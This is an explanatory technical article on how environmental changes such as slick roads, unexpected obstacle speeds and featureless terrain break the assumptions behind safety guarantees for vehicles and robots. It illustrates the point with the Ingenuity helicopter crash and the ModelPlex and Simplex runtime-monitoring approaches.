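# How changes in the operating environment invalidate design-time safety guarantees for vehicles and robots

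## What a design-time safety guarantee assumes, and how a changed environment breaks it

A design-time safety guarantee is a claim, made before a vehicle or robot enters service, that it will avoid a specified harm, such as hitting an obstacle or leaving its lane. Engineers support the claim with a mathematical proof, statistics on recorded data, or a documented argument backed by tests. Each method relies on assumptions about the operating environment, such as how well the tyres will grip, how far the camera will see, and how fast other objects will move. When murky water, glare or a flooded road makes those assumptions false, the guarantee no longer applies, even though no part of the machine has failed.

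Every such guarantee is therefore conditional. If the assumptions A hold, the safety property S holds. In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) proposed writing a system's whole safety argument as a theorem of this kind, with every assumption listed as a premise. Engineers can then ask what evidence supports each assumption, what would make it false, and what would happen if it were false. Such assumptions are called verification assumptions, and they may concern the starting state, the physics, the sensors or the surroundings.

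Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, make the condition precise by separating a guarantee about a model from a guarantee about a real machine:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model, x the data and other materials from the design stage, w the real machine, e its surroundings, and u all four together; ⊨ means "satisfies". Ĝ is the property that engineers established for the model, and G is the corresponding property of the machine in use. Assumption A allows engineers to infer G from Ĝ. The arrow is a one-way implication, so if A is false, they cannot conclude from the formula either that the real machine is safe or that it will crash.

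Researchers leave many of these assumptions unwritten. Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, of which safety was the most common kind. More than half of the labels they gave to assumptions (53.8%) concerned the model, while only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, a small share given how often safety depends on what a machine can sense. They acknowledge that page limits and writing habits in academic papers may explain some of that gap, so the count is weaker evidence about how deployed vehicles are engineered.

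### A proof that stays correct while the car crashes

Braking is a simple example. A vehicle moving at speed v with constant deceleration b stops after a distance of v²/(2b). If a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and its designers assume braking of at least 7 m/s², it needs at most 15²/(2 × 7) = 16.1 m to stop. Under this assumption, and ignoring reaction time, a controller that brakes fully for an obstacle 20 m ahead provably stops the car with at least 3.9 m to spare.

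On a slick road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking, the same car needs 15²/(2 × 3) = 37.5 m to stop, and it reaches the obstacle still moving at about 10 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it assumes the car can brake at 7 m/s² or better, which it can't do on this road.

Serious proofs have the same dependence in more places. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to show that a broad class of robot controllers never drives into an obstacle. Before it accelerates, the robot in one of their models must have more than this distance to the nearest obstacle:

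v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)(A·ε²/2 + ε(v + V))

The first term is the braking distance given above. The second is the distance an obstacle can cover at its top speed V while the robot brakes. The last covers the worst case in the interval ε between two control decisions, in which the robot accelerates at its maximum rate A and must then shed the extra speed. The proof therefore assumes a minimum braking deceleration, a maximum obstacle speed and a maximum delay between control decisions. Mitsch and colleagues write that verification can show that the model contains no bugs but "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic".

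One remedy is to assume less. Another version of the model includes terrain that cuts the robot's braking to some fraction of its nominal value, with a proof that the controller is safe as long as it plans for that worst case. For the car above, a fraction of 3/7 would cover the slick road. But the car must then plan for a stopping distance of 37.5 m on every road, even a dry one. With 20 m of clear view, it could drive at no more than about 11 m/s, where the original assumption allowed nearly 17. The weaker assumption still fails on ice that limits braking to 1 m/s², where the stopping distance grows to 112.5 m.

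### Proofs, statistics and safety cases

A proof over a model covers every possible run of the model, including runs that no tester would think of, and in that respect it is the strongest of the three kinds of guarantee. But it requires the environment to meet the model's assumptions at all times. If friction falls below the stated minimum or an obstacle exceeds the stated speed even once, the proof no longer applies to that run.

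Statistical guarantees start from sampled data and tolerate a stated rate of failure. Li and colleagues recommend a standard form for them:

Pr over data sets [ Pr over runs [safe] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee means that at least 99% of the data sets engineers might have collected would lead to a system that is safe on at least 95% of its runs. Here α is the risk that remains in operation, and δ is the risk that the sample was unrepresentative. Both figures hold only if the runs in service come from the same distribution as the data. If there is a distribution shift, meaning that the conditions or data the machine meets in use differ from those developers used for design and testing, the calculation no longer applies. Basic conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound new ones, has the same weakness.

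This assumption is weak because a machine does not encounter conditions at random. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that developers train a car's perception on shuffled images from many trips in varied weather, while the car will probably meet only one kind of weather on any given trip. Suppose one trip in twenty is foggy, and the system fails on every foggy trip but no others. A guarantee that it succeeds on 95% of all trips would still hold, but it would not protect passengers on the foggy ones.

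The third kind is an engineering argument, usually in the form of a safety case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a safety case as documented evidence joined by a structured chain of arguments. It may contain proofs and statistics, but people judge whether the evidence shows that the system is "acceptably safe". Most of its assumptions about the environment are set out in the operational design domain (ODD), the declared conditions in which a system is meant to work. The standard definition, reproduced in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), covers limits on weather, place and time of day, as well as the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should demonstrate that the vehicle is safe inside these conditions, detects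 when they no longer hold, and then hands over to a human driver or reaches a state of minimal risk.

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The rules follow a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also keep monitoring and reporting its performance after deployment, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). This monitoring requirement makes sense only if the safety argument made before deployment can turn out to be wrong.

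### How an environment shifts

The four kinds of change that matter most for vehicles and robots each affect a different part of the loop between the machine and its surroundings.

A covariate shift changes the sensor inputs but not how they should be interpreted. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that flies at night after its developers trained its vision system on daytime images. Pedestrians look different in the dark, but the system should still label them as pedestrians. Formally, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, while the distribution of labels given inputs p(y | x) stays the same.

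A semantic shift occurs when the system encounters something it has no adequate category for. For example, a warehouse robot may misclassify a new type of obstacle even if its image of the obstacle is clear.

Changed dynamics alter how the vehicle responds to commands, as when a road is slick or a gust of wind hits a loaded drone. The camera image may look normal in both cases.

The behaviour of other agents can also change. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Arnsberger and colleagues, 2016) verifies a simulated service robot on the assumption that nothing around it moves faster than 0.2 m/s. If the true maximum is 0.15 m/s, the robot always stops in time. If an obstacle approaches at 0.25 m/s, the robot can brake too late, even though its sensors, its motors and the floor have not changed.

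Authors name these categories differently. For instance, some of the work that Hodge and colleagues review classifies a change in tyre friction as "semantic shift". The distinctions are still worth keeping, because success against one kind of change is poor evidence of success against another. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, compared learning methods under several kinds of shift and found that the ranking depended on which part of the interaction had changed, with no method best in every case. A claim that a robot is "robust to distribution shift" is therefore incomplete unless the kind of shift is specified.

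### Shift inside the declared domain

Some of these changes leave a vehicle inside its ODD, so a developer cannot simply guard the boundary and trust the guarantee within it. Hodge and colleagues explain why with a drawing of nested regions. The outermost, W, is everything the system could encounter in the world. It contains C, the ODD, which contains M, the designer's model of the ODD. M is smaller than C because nobody can collect data on every condition the ODD permits. M also has holes, which they label B, where the data existed but the model did not learn from them properly.

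Their example is a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside C. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside C but outside M. A sign that the detector failed to learn because of how its developers tuned the training falls in one of the holes. The detector may get all three wrong, but the declared domain excludes only the Chinese sign. Inputs unlike the data behind a learned component are called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The rare European sign shows that an input can be OOD for the model even when the car is where its makers said it could go.

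The same picture applies to a physical model. Suppose an ODD permits rain, and the engineers never measured braking deceleration below 5 m/s² in their tests on wet asphalt. An oily stretch of road in the rain that allows only 3 m/s² is inside the ODD but outside the model. Checking the map, the time and the weather report would not reveal the problem. For a car meant to drive anywhere, C and W are the same, so every shift it meets will be of this internal kind.

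### Monitors, alarms and fallbacks

A broken assumption does not always lead to an accident. The car on the slick road is in no danger if the next 50 m are empty. Rushby points out that the current situation may not depend on the assumption that failed, and he regards anything from a log entry to an immediate recovery manoeuvre as a reasonable response. Sinha and colleagues note that a drone is less likely to crash if it fails to detect an unfamiliar bird far away than if it fails to detect a nearby tree. However, the violation removes the reason for expecting safety, so the outcome depends on margins and luck.

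A changed environment can also break a safety guarantee without anyone noticing, unless the system checks the guarantee's assumptions. A runtime monitor is software that tests during operation whether a given condition still holds. It can raise a false alarm when the condition holds, or miss an alarm when it doesn't. Lowering the alarm threshold generally reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. A monitor that runs ten checks a second and raises a false alarm on one in a thousand will raise about 36 false alarms an hour. For this reason, Hodge and colleagues want requirements for out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors to state both a detection rate and the corresponding false-alarm rate, rather than ask for "a robust OOD detector".

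Some assumptions cannot be checked directly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that a monitor can detect a violation only if the system exposes the relevant state to it. Rushby gives the example of a Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005. The software in its motion-sensing unit was designed on the assumption that at most one accelerometer would be faulty when it restarted. Two were faulty, and the autopilot reacted to essentially random inputs. The software had no reliable way to count its own faulty sensors. This was a failure of parts rather than of the environment, but a system can have the same difficulty checking assumptions about its environment.

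Wibowo and colleagues construct a case in which a robot's initial observations don't reveal a change. The robot starts on the left side of a room 70% of the time, and its camera reports the side correctly. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but someone has also mirrored the camera image, so the camera still reports "left" in 70% of starts. A monitor that compares these reports with past ones finds no difference, even though every report is now wrong. The error can be detected only when the robot moves and the image shifts the wrong way.

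A fallback is a simpler or safer behaviour that takes over after an alarm. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) lists reduced autonomy, confinement to a smaller area, a request for human help and a switch to a more cautious controller. Fallbacks also rely on assumptions. A drone that lands whenever its vision may be unreliable could land on a busy road, so Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should design the monitor and the fallback together.

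The timing of the alarm matters as much as the choice of manoeuvre. If the car detects that the road is slick only when it brakes for the obstacle 20 m ahead, the alarm is correct but too late, because the fallback is to brake and stopping now takes 37.5 m. To prevent the collision, the monitor would have to estimate the grip earlier, from gentle braking or small wheel slips, and slow the car to 11 m/s before the obstacle comes into view.

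## The Mars helicopter Ingenuity over featureless sand

Ingenuity was a 1.8 kg helicopter that travelled to Mars with NASA's Perseverance rover. In April 2021, it became the first aircraft to fly on another planet. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built it for up to five test flights in 30 days, but the helicopter made 72 flights in almost three years, until a hard landing on 18 January 2024 destroyed its rotor. Investigators traced the accident to the sand ripples below, which had too few visible features for the navigation system to track.

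### How the helicopter measured its own motion

Mars has no satellite navigation and no strong magnetic field, and radio signals take too long for a pilot on Earth to steer. The helicopter therefore had to estimate its position, velocity and attitude (its tilt and heading) on board. Grip, Lam and colleagues, in *Flight Control System for NASA’s Mars Helicopter*, describe how it did so. Inertial sensors measured acceleration and rotation, and a laser rangefinder measured the distance to the ground. Summing the accelerations gives a velocity, but the small errors accumulate as well. A downward-looking camera, taking 30 black-and-white images a second, supplied the correction:

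1. The software took one image as a base and picked out corners, which are points that contrast sharply with the pixels around them. It kept up to 28 in each of nine tiles, or 252 in all.
2. For each corner, it calculated the line of sight from the camera and extended that line until it met the ground, which the designers assumed to be a plane of known slope. This gave an estimated location for that patch of ground.
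3. In later images, it searched for the small square of pixels surrounding each corner.
4. It also predicted from the inertial measurements where each square should appear, and compared the prediction with the place where it found the square.
5. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, used these differences to correct the position, velocity and attitude.

As features left the view, the software chose a new base image and started again.

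If a camera at height h isn't rotating and a point directly below it drifts across the view at ω radians per second, the camera's horizontal speed is v = hω. At a height of 12 m, a speed of 0.5 m/s makes the ground drift by about 2.4° per second. Bare sand may have no features distinct enough to measure that drift from, however well the camera works.

The rangefinder still gives height and vertical speed, but horizontal speed then depends on the inertial sensors. If the tilt estimate is wrong by a constant 1°, the software will count part of Martian gravity as sideways acceleration, about 3.7 × sin 1° = 0.065 m/s². After 12 seconds, its velocity estimate will be off by almost 0.8 m/s. A controller that brings the estimated sideways speed to zero would then leave the helicopter drifting at almost 0.8 m/s, which is above the landing gear's limit of 0.5 m/s.

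### What the designers assumed about the ground

JPL designed the system for flat, pebbly, well-textured terrain, according to its *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). The plan described by Grip and colleagues allowed ground height to vary by about 10% of the flight height and landing sites to slope by up to 10°. Operators would inspect each site in advance.

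These were declared operating conditions, in effect an ODD, and the case for safety within them was an engineering argument based on simulations and tests, not a formal proof. The team simulated 247 flights with varying wind, air density, terrain shape and texture, and sensor errors, and the simulated landings stayed well within the limits. They also tested the navigation outdoors on a commercial drone and flew a development model in a chamber at Martian air density. The software used conventional methods, including corner detection, image matching and a Kalman filter, rather than a trained neural network.

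The design paper's table of assumed environmental values gives numerical limits for air density, wind and slope, but none for visual texture. Varying the texture in simulation is useful, but it doesn't give operators a minimum to check new terrain against.

Roboticists already knew that this kind of navigation needs texture. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) describes parts of Meridiani Planum, the plain that the Opportunity rover explored, where it was difficult or nearly impossible to find enough texture nearby. On such terrain, visual odometry, which estimates motion from successive images, sometimes fails completely.

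### How a longer mission changed the terrain

After the first five flights, NASA began using Ingenuity to scout for the rover, which took it away from the test site the team had chosen for its flat ground. Slides from a JPL seminar compare the design with the first 16 flights under the heading "The Power of Margins". The helicopter had flown 12 m above the ground against a design figure of 5 m, covered 625 m in one flight against 300 m, and stayed up for 170 seconds against 90. These margins show that it could exceed its design requirements, but not how it would navigate over a different surface.

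The team knew that Flight 9, in July 2021, would take Ingenuity outside its design conditions. The route crossed Séítah, a region of slopes and sandy ripples, and the navigation algorithm had no means of handling steep, undulating ground. Before the flight, chief pilot Håvard Grip and chief engineer Bob Balaram called the risk "significantly elevated" in NASA's *We're Going Big for Flight 9* (2021). They went ahead partly because Ingenuity had been robust on earlier flights.

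NASA's *Flight 9 Was a Nail-Biter, but Ingenuity Came Through With Flying Colors* explains that features at different heights cross the camera's view at different rates, and an algorithm built for flat ground treats the difference as movement of the helicopter. The resulting heading errors can send it off course. Ingenuity's team simulated Flight 9, slowed the helicopter where it dipped into a crater, adjusted the software's parameters and chose a landing area with a radius of 50 m. Ingenuity landed about 47 m from the centre, so it needed the large landing area.

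In November 2022 the team dealt with the flat-ground assumption more directly. NASA's *Flight 34 Was Short But Significant* (2022) describes a software update that let the helicopter use elevation maps to distinguish changes in the terrain from its own movements, and divert from hazards when landing. Ingenuity still needed visible texture on the ground, because elevation maps supply only the ground's shape.

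By January 2024 Ingenuity had completed 71 flights without a crash that ended its mission. If those flights had been independent samples of the conditions on Flight 72, they would put the chance of such a crash below about 4% per flight, with 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/71)). However, *It's sort of been invincible until this moment* (Wall, 2024) reports that only the last four flights, including Flight 72, took place over the sandy patch. For the three earlier flights there, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 63%. Consecutive flights of one helicopter are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that the long record provided little evidence about flying over the sand. The earlier flights were much better evidence about the battery, motors and rotors, which every flight used.

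### From Flight 70 to the crash

On 22 December 2023, Ingenuity's Flight 70 crossed the widest stretch of relatively featureless terrain the helicopter had yet flown over (JPL, *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70*, 2024). Travis Brown, Ingenuity's chief engineer, later said at a briefing that the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on that flight, though its performance was still within the range seen on earlier flights (SpaceNews).

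The trouble became serious on Flight 71, on 6 January. The helicopter was supposed to fly 358 m in 124 seconds but landed after 71 m and 35 seconds, according to Universe Magazine's *Ingenuity made an early landing due to the “featureless” of Mars* (2024). Problems with visual navigation had triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down at a horizontal speed of about 2.5 m/s, five times the design limit, then bounced and ploughed through the sand without apparent damage. The investigators gave that speed at their briefing in December 2024, so the planners of the next flight may not have known it, but they did know the probable cause of the early landing. In a post on 10 January, quoted by Digital Trends (2024), JPL said that sand ripples "with few or no rocks" had challenged the navigation system.

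Flight 72, eight days after that post, was a short vertical hop to check the helicopter's systems and photograph the area. According to JPL, Ingenuity climbed to 12 m, hovered and took pictures, then began its descent 19 seconds into the flight. At around 20 seconds the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

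Almost the whole descent therefore took place after tracking had become inadequate. The helicopter also could not correct its course in the last metre, because the designers had programmed the system to ignore the camera and rangefinder there in case dust corrupted their readings.

In the most likely scenario, Ingenuity hit the side of a sand ripple while moving sideways at high speed. Grip told CBS News that the slope was probably the steepest of any of its landings. The body tilted to match the slope, and the stiff rotor tilted with it, which put large bending loads on the fast-moving blades. All four blades snapped about a third of the way in from the tip. The damaged rotor then vibrated so violently that it tore the rest of one blade off at the root, and the extra demand for power cut off communications. The team regained contact the next day, but images did not reveal the severe damage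 until six days after the flight.

### How certain the investigators are

JPL and AeroVironment, the drone company that helped develop Ingenuity, ran the investigation without a flight recorder or witnesses. At the briefing, Grip said the root cause was degraded navigation over "visually bland terrain, possibly in combination with high local slopes". He said that several scenarios fitted the data and that the team believed this one was the most likely.

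Some links in this chain are better supported than others. The loss of features has the strongest support because it appears in the data that Ingenuity sent during the flight. The high sideways speed is an inference from photographs, which show disturbed sand and signs of a bounce. The explanation that bending loads broke the blades is based on the similar breaks in all four blades and on a structural analysis. It replaced an earlier theory, which Wall reported a week after the accident, that the blades had struck the ground.

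The order of events around touchdown is the least certain part of the account. SpaceNews reported that Grip acknowledged fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 could have made the blades break just before landing instead of after it, in which case a weakened part would have contributed to the accident. In the preferred scenario, the blades broke under a load they were not designed to carry, so no part had to fail first.

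In December 2024 JPL expected to publish the full assessment as a NASA technical report within a few weeks. Two years later the report does not appear to be public. Without it, outside engineers cannot compare the number of tracked features with the velocity estimates, or check how well the alternative scenarios fit.

### What could have served as a warning

Ingenuity carried runtime monitors. JPL's *NASA’s Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Flies Again After Unscheduled Landing* (2023) describes LAND_NOW, a program that landed the helicopter as soon as possible if any of a few dozen abnormal conditions arose. LAND_NOW ended Flight 53 after 74 seconds, apparently because images from the navigation camera were not synchronized with the inertial data.

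On Flight 71 the helicopter also responded to its navigation trouble, but it still landed at five times the permitted sideways speed. The weakness was in its fallback, which was to land where it was. Ingenuity could not stay in the air for long and was unstable without constant control, so Grip and colleagues gave it no other safe mode. They acknowledged the risks. A safe landing needs a good estimate of horizontal velocity, which the helicopter lacks when it loses track of the ground.

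An alarm during Flight 72 would probably have achieved even less. The helicopter lost the features it was tracking about a second after it began its planned descent, so it was already landing when an alarm could have ordered it to land. This is an inference from the published timeline. It suggests that a useful warning had to come before take-off, and preferably before the helicopter entered the sand.

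The number of features tracked in each image might have provided such a warning, though this too is an inference from the design, not a published finding of the investigation. The software needed those features for every correction, and operators could have compared the counts from Flight 70 with those from rockier ground. They could also have run the corner detector on existing photographs of the route ahead. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity had a related check years earlier. If their software tracked too few points, it rejected the visual estimate and kept the one from the wheels and inertial sensors. Unlike a helicopter in flight, a rover can then stop and wait.

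A feature count can also be misleading. In The Space Review's *The ongoing triumph of Ingenuity*, the leader of AeroVironment's team writes that the helicopter may have begun to chase its own shadow as it descended. The edge of a shadow can have sharp corners, but they move with the aircraft, so a monitor could count plenty of features while the velocity estimate was wrong. A better monitor would also check whether the camera's motion estimate agreed with the inertial sensors. Its alarm threshold would still have been hard to set, because the team had so few flights over bland terrain to learn from.

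After Flight 71, the safest choice was to stop flying, because Ingenuity was already on the sand and any flight would begin there. According to The Space Review, most of the team had said they would rather keep testing the helicopter's limits than retire it. That was a reasonable risk for an uncrewed demonstrator that had already outlived its planned mission many times over. For Ingenuity's successors, the investigators recommended navigation that can cope with terrain with few features, and more robust handling of flight data when something goes wrong.

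## ModelPlex and the check that the physics still matches the proof

Ingenuity's engineers had no numerical limit on ground texture for a monitor to check. A mathematical proof is a better starting point because every condition it relies on is written in exact form. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) showed how to turn those conditions into a runtime monitor automatically, along with a proof that the monitor checks enough of them.

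ModelPlex applies to hybrid systems, which are mathematical models that combine a computer's step-by-step decisions with differential equations for the physical motion in between. A proof about such a model does not apply to a machine that behaves differently. Engineers cannot prove in advance that the machine matches the model, because they would need an exact description of the machine, and any such description is another model. ModelPlex instead makes a narrower check, testing in every control cycle whether the model could have produced the values the sensors just measured.

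### From a proof to a formula over measurements

The running example in the paper is a water tank that must not overflow. It can hold m litres and currently holds x. At least once every ε seconds, a controller sets the net inflow f to a value between −1 litre per second and (m − x)/ε. The upper limit keeps the tank from overfilling before the next decision. Between decisions the level follows the differential equation x′ = f. The engineers first prove a safety theorem:

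φ → [α*]ψ

Here α is one round of the model, a decision followed by motion, and α* is any number of rounds. φ is the starting condition and ψ the safety property, 0 ≤ x ≤ m. The square brackets mean "after every run". The monitor comes from a different formula about the same model:

⟨α⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

The angle brackets mean "after at least one run", t is the time since the last decision, and the plus signs mark newly measured values. The formula is true if some run of the model leads from the previous measurements to the new ones. ModelPlex reduces it to arithmetic:

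1. It gives the formula to a theorem prover as if it were a theorem.
2. The prover takes the model apart. It replaces the controller's choice with "there is some flow within the limits" and the differential equation with its solution, x + f·t. It then substitutes the measured flow and time for the unknown ones.
3. The prover discards every condition that is always true. It cannot prove the others in advance, because they depend on what the sensors will measure. These open proof goals, joined by "and", become the monitor.

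For the tank, the result is

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

If this formula has been true for every pair of consecutive measurements since a safe start, the original theorem applies to the run so far and the tank is safe now. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes the result as a single proof that engineers mostly complete ahead of time, with a few critical measurements filling in the parts that link it to reality. The onboard computer only has to evaluate a formula.

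Derithe monitor automatically also prevents mistakes. The model resets its clock with t := 0, and an engineer writing a monitor by hand might copy this as the condition t⁺ = 0, which is wrong because the clock has been running since the reset. An engineer might also monitor the safety property itself, which would raise the alarm only after the tank had overflowed.

### The controller's choices and the physics

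The formula checks both the controller and the physics, and ModelPlex can also generate a separate monitor for the controller. Suppose a 10-litre tank holds 9.5 litres and the controller runs once a second, so the inflow limit is 0.5 litres per second. If the controller commands 0.8, the controller monitor rejects the command before it reaches the valves, and an action that engineers have proved safe replaces it. The source of the command doesn't matter, so the controller can be an unverified neural network.

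Now suppose the controller commands a permitted 0.2, but a second later the tank holds 9.9 litres instead of 9.7. The command was correct, but the physics did not match the model. The model monitor, which compares successive measurements, detects the mismatch only after the extra water has entered the tank.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove separate theorems for bad commands and for violations of the modeled physics. A bad command is always recoverable because the fallback can replace it before it takes effect. A physics violation is recoverable if the fallback takes over as soon as the violation starts. But the monitor detects the violation only in later measurements, and "there is no way of reverting time". The physics theorem also assumes that the machine follows the model again once the fallback is in control.

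### Why one cycle can be too late

The braking car is travelling at 15 m/s when it brakes fully for an obstacle 20 m ahead. At the assumed deceleration of 7 m/s², it should lose at least 0.7 m/s in each 0.1 s control cycle, but on the slick road it loses only 0.3 m/s. The controller monitor does not raise an alarm, because full braking is the right command. The model monitor raises one after the first cycle, because the speed is 14.7 m/s instead of 14.3 m/s or less.

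By then the car has covered about 1.5 m. It has 18.5 m left and needs 36 m to stop. The fallback is to brake, which the car is already doing, so it still hits the obstacle.

Even so, the alarm comes earlier than it would with some other monitors. For example, a monitor could check whether the model predicts that the car can still stop in the remaining distance. After the first cycle, the model predicts a stopping distance of 15.4 m, which seems to leave 3 m to spare. That check would not fail until almost half a second after braking began.

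The alarm comes too late because nothing revealed the lack of grip before the emergency. If the car brakes gently at 2 m/s² on the way, it loses 0.2 m/s per cycle on the slick road, as it would on a dry one. A monitor that compares only speeds raises no alarm, because gentle braking needs no more grip than the slick road provides. An earlier hard stop would have revealed the problem and let the car slow down before it encountered the obstacle.

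Mitsch and Platzer add a prediction monitor because the model monitor may react too late. Engineers set a bound on how far the real physics might depart from the model, and before each command takes effect, the monitor checks whether any departure within that bound could make the system unsafe by the next cycle. If so, the fallback takes over. This protects against a disturbance lasting one cycle, but it would not protect the car. Even with a bound that allows for braking of only 3 m/s², the car still has those apparent 3 m to spare after the first cycle, so the monitor would allow the command. To cover a whole stop on a slick road, the engineers would have to redo the safety proof with the lower deceleration.

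### Noisy and partly hidden measurements

An exact model produces a monitor that is too strict for real hardware. Platzer gives the example of a bouncing ball model that assumes the ball loses no speed when it hits the ground. The model's monitors are provably correct, but any real ball violates them. Mitsch and Platzer therefore extended ModelPlex in 2018 to handle sensors with limited accuracy and actuators that don't follow commands exactly.

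With noisy sensors, the monitor checks whether at least one set of possible true values would explain the measurements, but the controller must choose actions that are safe for every possible true value. The guarantee also requires that sensor error never exceed a known bound Δ and that actuator disturbances stay within their own bound. Mitsch and Platzer leave the detection of faulty sensors and the correction of outliers to other software. A change in the environment can also break the sensor condition, for example when glare pushes a working camera's error beyond its bound.

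Tolerance for noise makes slow deviations harder to detect. If the car's speed sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25 m/s, the difference between two readings can be wrong by up to 0.5 m/s, so the monitor must accept any measured drop of 0.2 m/s or more. If the sensor always reads slightly high by the same amount, the measured drop on the slick road is a steady 0.3 m/s per cycle, and a monitor that compares only consecutive readings will never raise an alarm. In general, such a monitor can overlook a deviation of up to 2Δ(n + 1) over n steps.

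Mitsch and Platzer solve this with a rolling estimator, which carries forward the range of true values that fits all the readings so far. On the slick road, the real speed moves another 0.4 m/s away from the model's prediction each cycle, so within three cycles no true speed would fit all the readings. This can delay detection by up to 0.2 s, in which the car travels about 3 m.

The extended monitors were tested in simulation, in batches of 100 runs with 50 control cycles each. With perfect sensors, they classified every step correctly. With noisy sensors, the train-control monitor passed no step that violated the model, but 6% of the steps that the water-tank monitor passed were violations. The water-tank monitor also raised false alarms on about 7% of the steps that complied with the model. The missed violations are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees safety but not the detection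 of every deviation, because the controller keeps a margin for errors within the bound.

The team derived monitors for road traffic control and for the obstacle-avoiding ground robots mentioned earlier, but did not simulate them. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to a field test. It turned verified models into verified machine code and evaluated the controller and monitors on commodity robot hardware. Its chain of proofs covers the software, which leaves open whether the physical environment matches the model.

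All these monitors give a yes-or-no answer, whereas one for an underwater pipeline inspector estimates the probability that its assumptions hold.

### The Simplex architecture and its backup

ModelPlex uses the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. A capable but unverified controller normally drives the machine, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when a monitor finds that the first is about to let the machine leave the safe region. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup. Platzer notes that ModelPlex differs from the original Simplex design by checking the physics as well as the controller's commands. Simplex is still a standard proposal, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends it as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that rely on large general-purpose neural networks.

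The arrangement works well when the environment disturbs only the main controller. For example, glare that confuses a neural network steering by camera doesn't affect a backup that brakes on a radar signal. The arrangement works badly when the main controller and the backup share the broken assumption, as on the slick road, where both rely on the same tyres. Ingenuity's emergency landing had this weakness because it needed the velocity estimate whose loss had triggered the landing.

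In this situation, Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee safety only if the real physics stays within a known distance of the model, because engineers can then design the fallback to start early enough. Without such a bound, the fallback is only a best effort to reduce harm, and large deviations from the model between measurements are unsafe "no matter how hard a controller tries".

Engineers can address this problem by verifying the backup under weaker assumptions than the main controller uses. A backup proved safe for braking of 3 m/s² would handle the slick road, but with 20 m of view the monitor would have to limit the car to 11 m/s on every road, however good the main controller was. Simplex therefore lets engineers use an unverified controller safely, but planning for bad conditions still limits the car's speed in good ones.

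### Other ways to check a guarantee in operation

ModelPlex needs a verified hybrid model, which many robots don't have. In *Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions*, Zudaire, Gorostiaga and colleagues start from a drone's task plan instead. Planning software guarantees that the plan will achieve its goal on a simplified map of discrete locations. Engineers then list by hand the plan's assumptions about the real world, and a tool compiles the list into monitors that use a known, constant amount of memory.

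The main concern is silent failure. A drone searching for a missing person may photograph an area while tilted, miss part of the ground and report that nobody is there. One monitor therefore checks that the drone is within 1 m of its target, above 8 m and tilted by less than about 3° in roll and pitch while it takes the picture. In real flights, a small Parrot quadcopter searched a grid of 4 m squares while the monitors logged violations for people to examine afterwards.

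The other tests used a simulated fixed-wing aircraft on patrol in steadily rising wind. The monitors simulated the aircraft's path ahead of time so they could warn before an assumption failed. When they predicted that the aircraft would miss one location by more than 100 m, the system computed a new route. It also adjusted the airspeed to compensate for head and tail winds, and ordered the aircraft home when the wind became too strong. In another simulated mission, the plan itself included responses to the warnings, and the aircraft skipped a location it could not reach and later aborted the mission.

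These responses are more varied than a single emergency fallback, and they come earlier. But no proof shows that the hand-written list is complete. If the engineers forget that the plan depends on calm air, no monitor will check the wind. ModelPlex prevents such omissions for everything in the verified model, but not for anything the model leaves out. Zudaire and colleagues give no rates of missed or false alarms, so their flights show that the method runs on small computers but not how reliably it warns.

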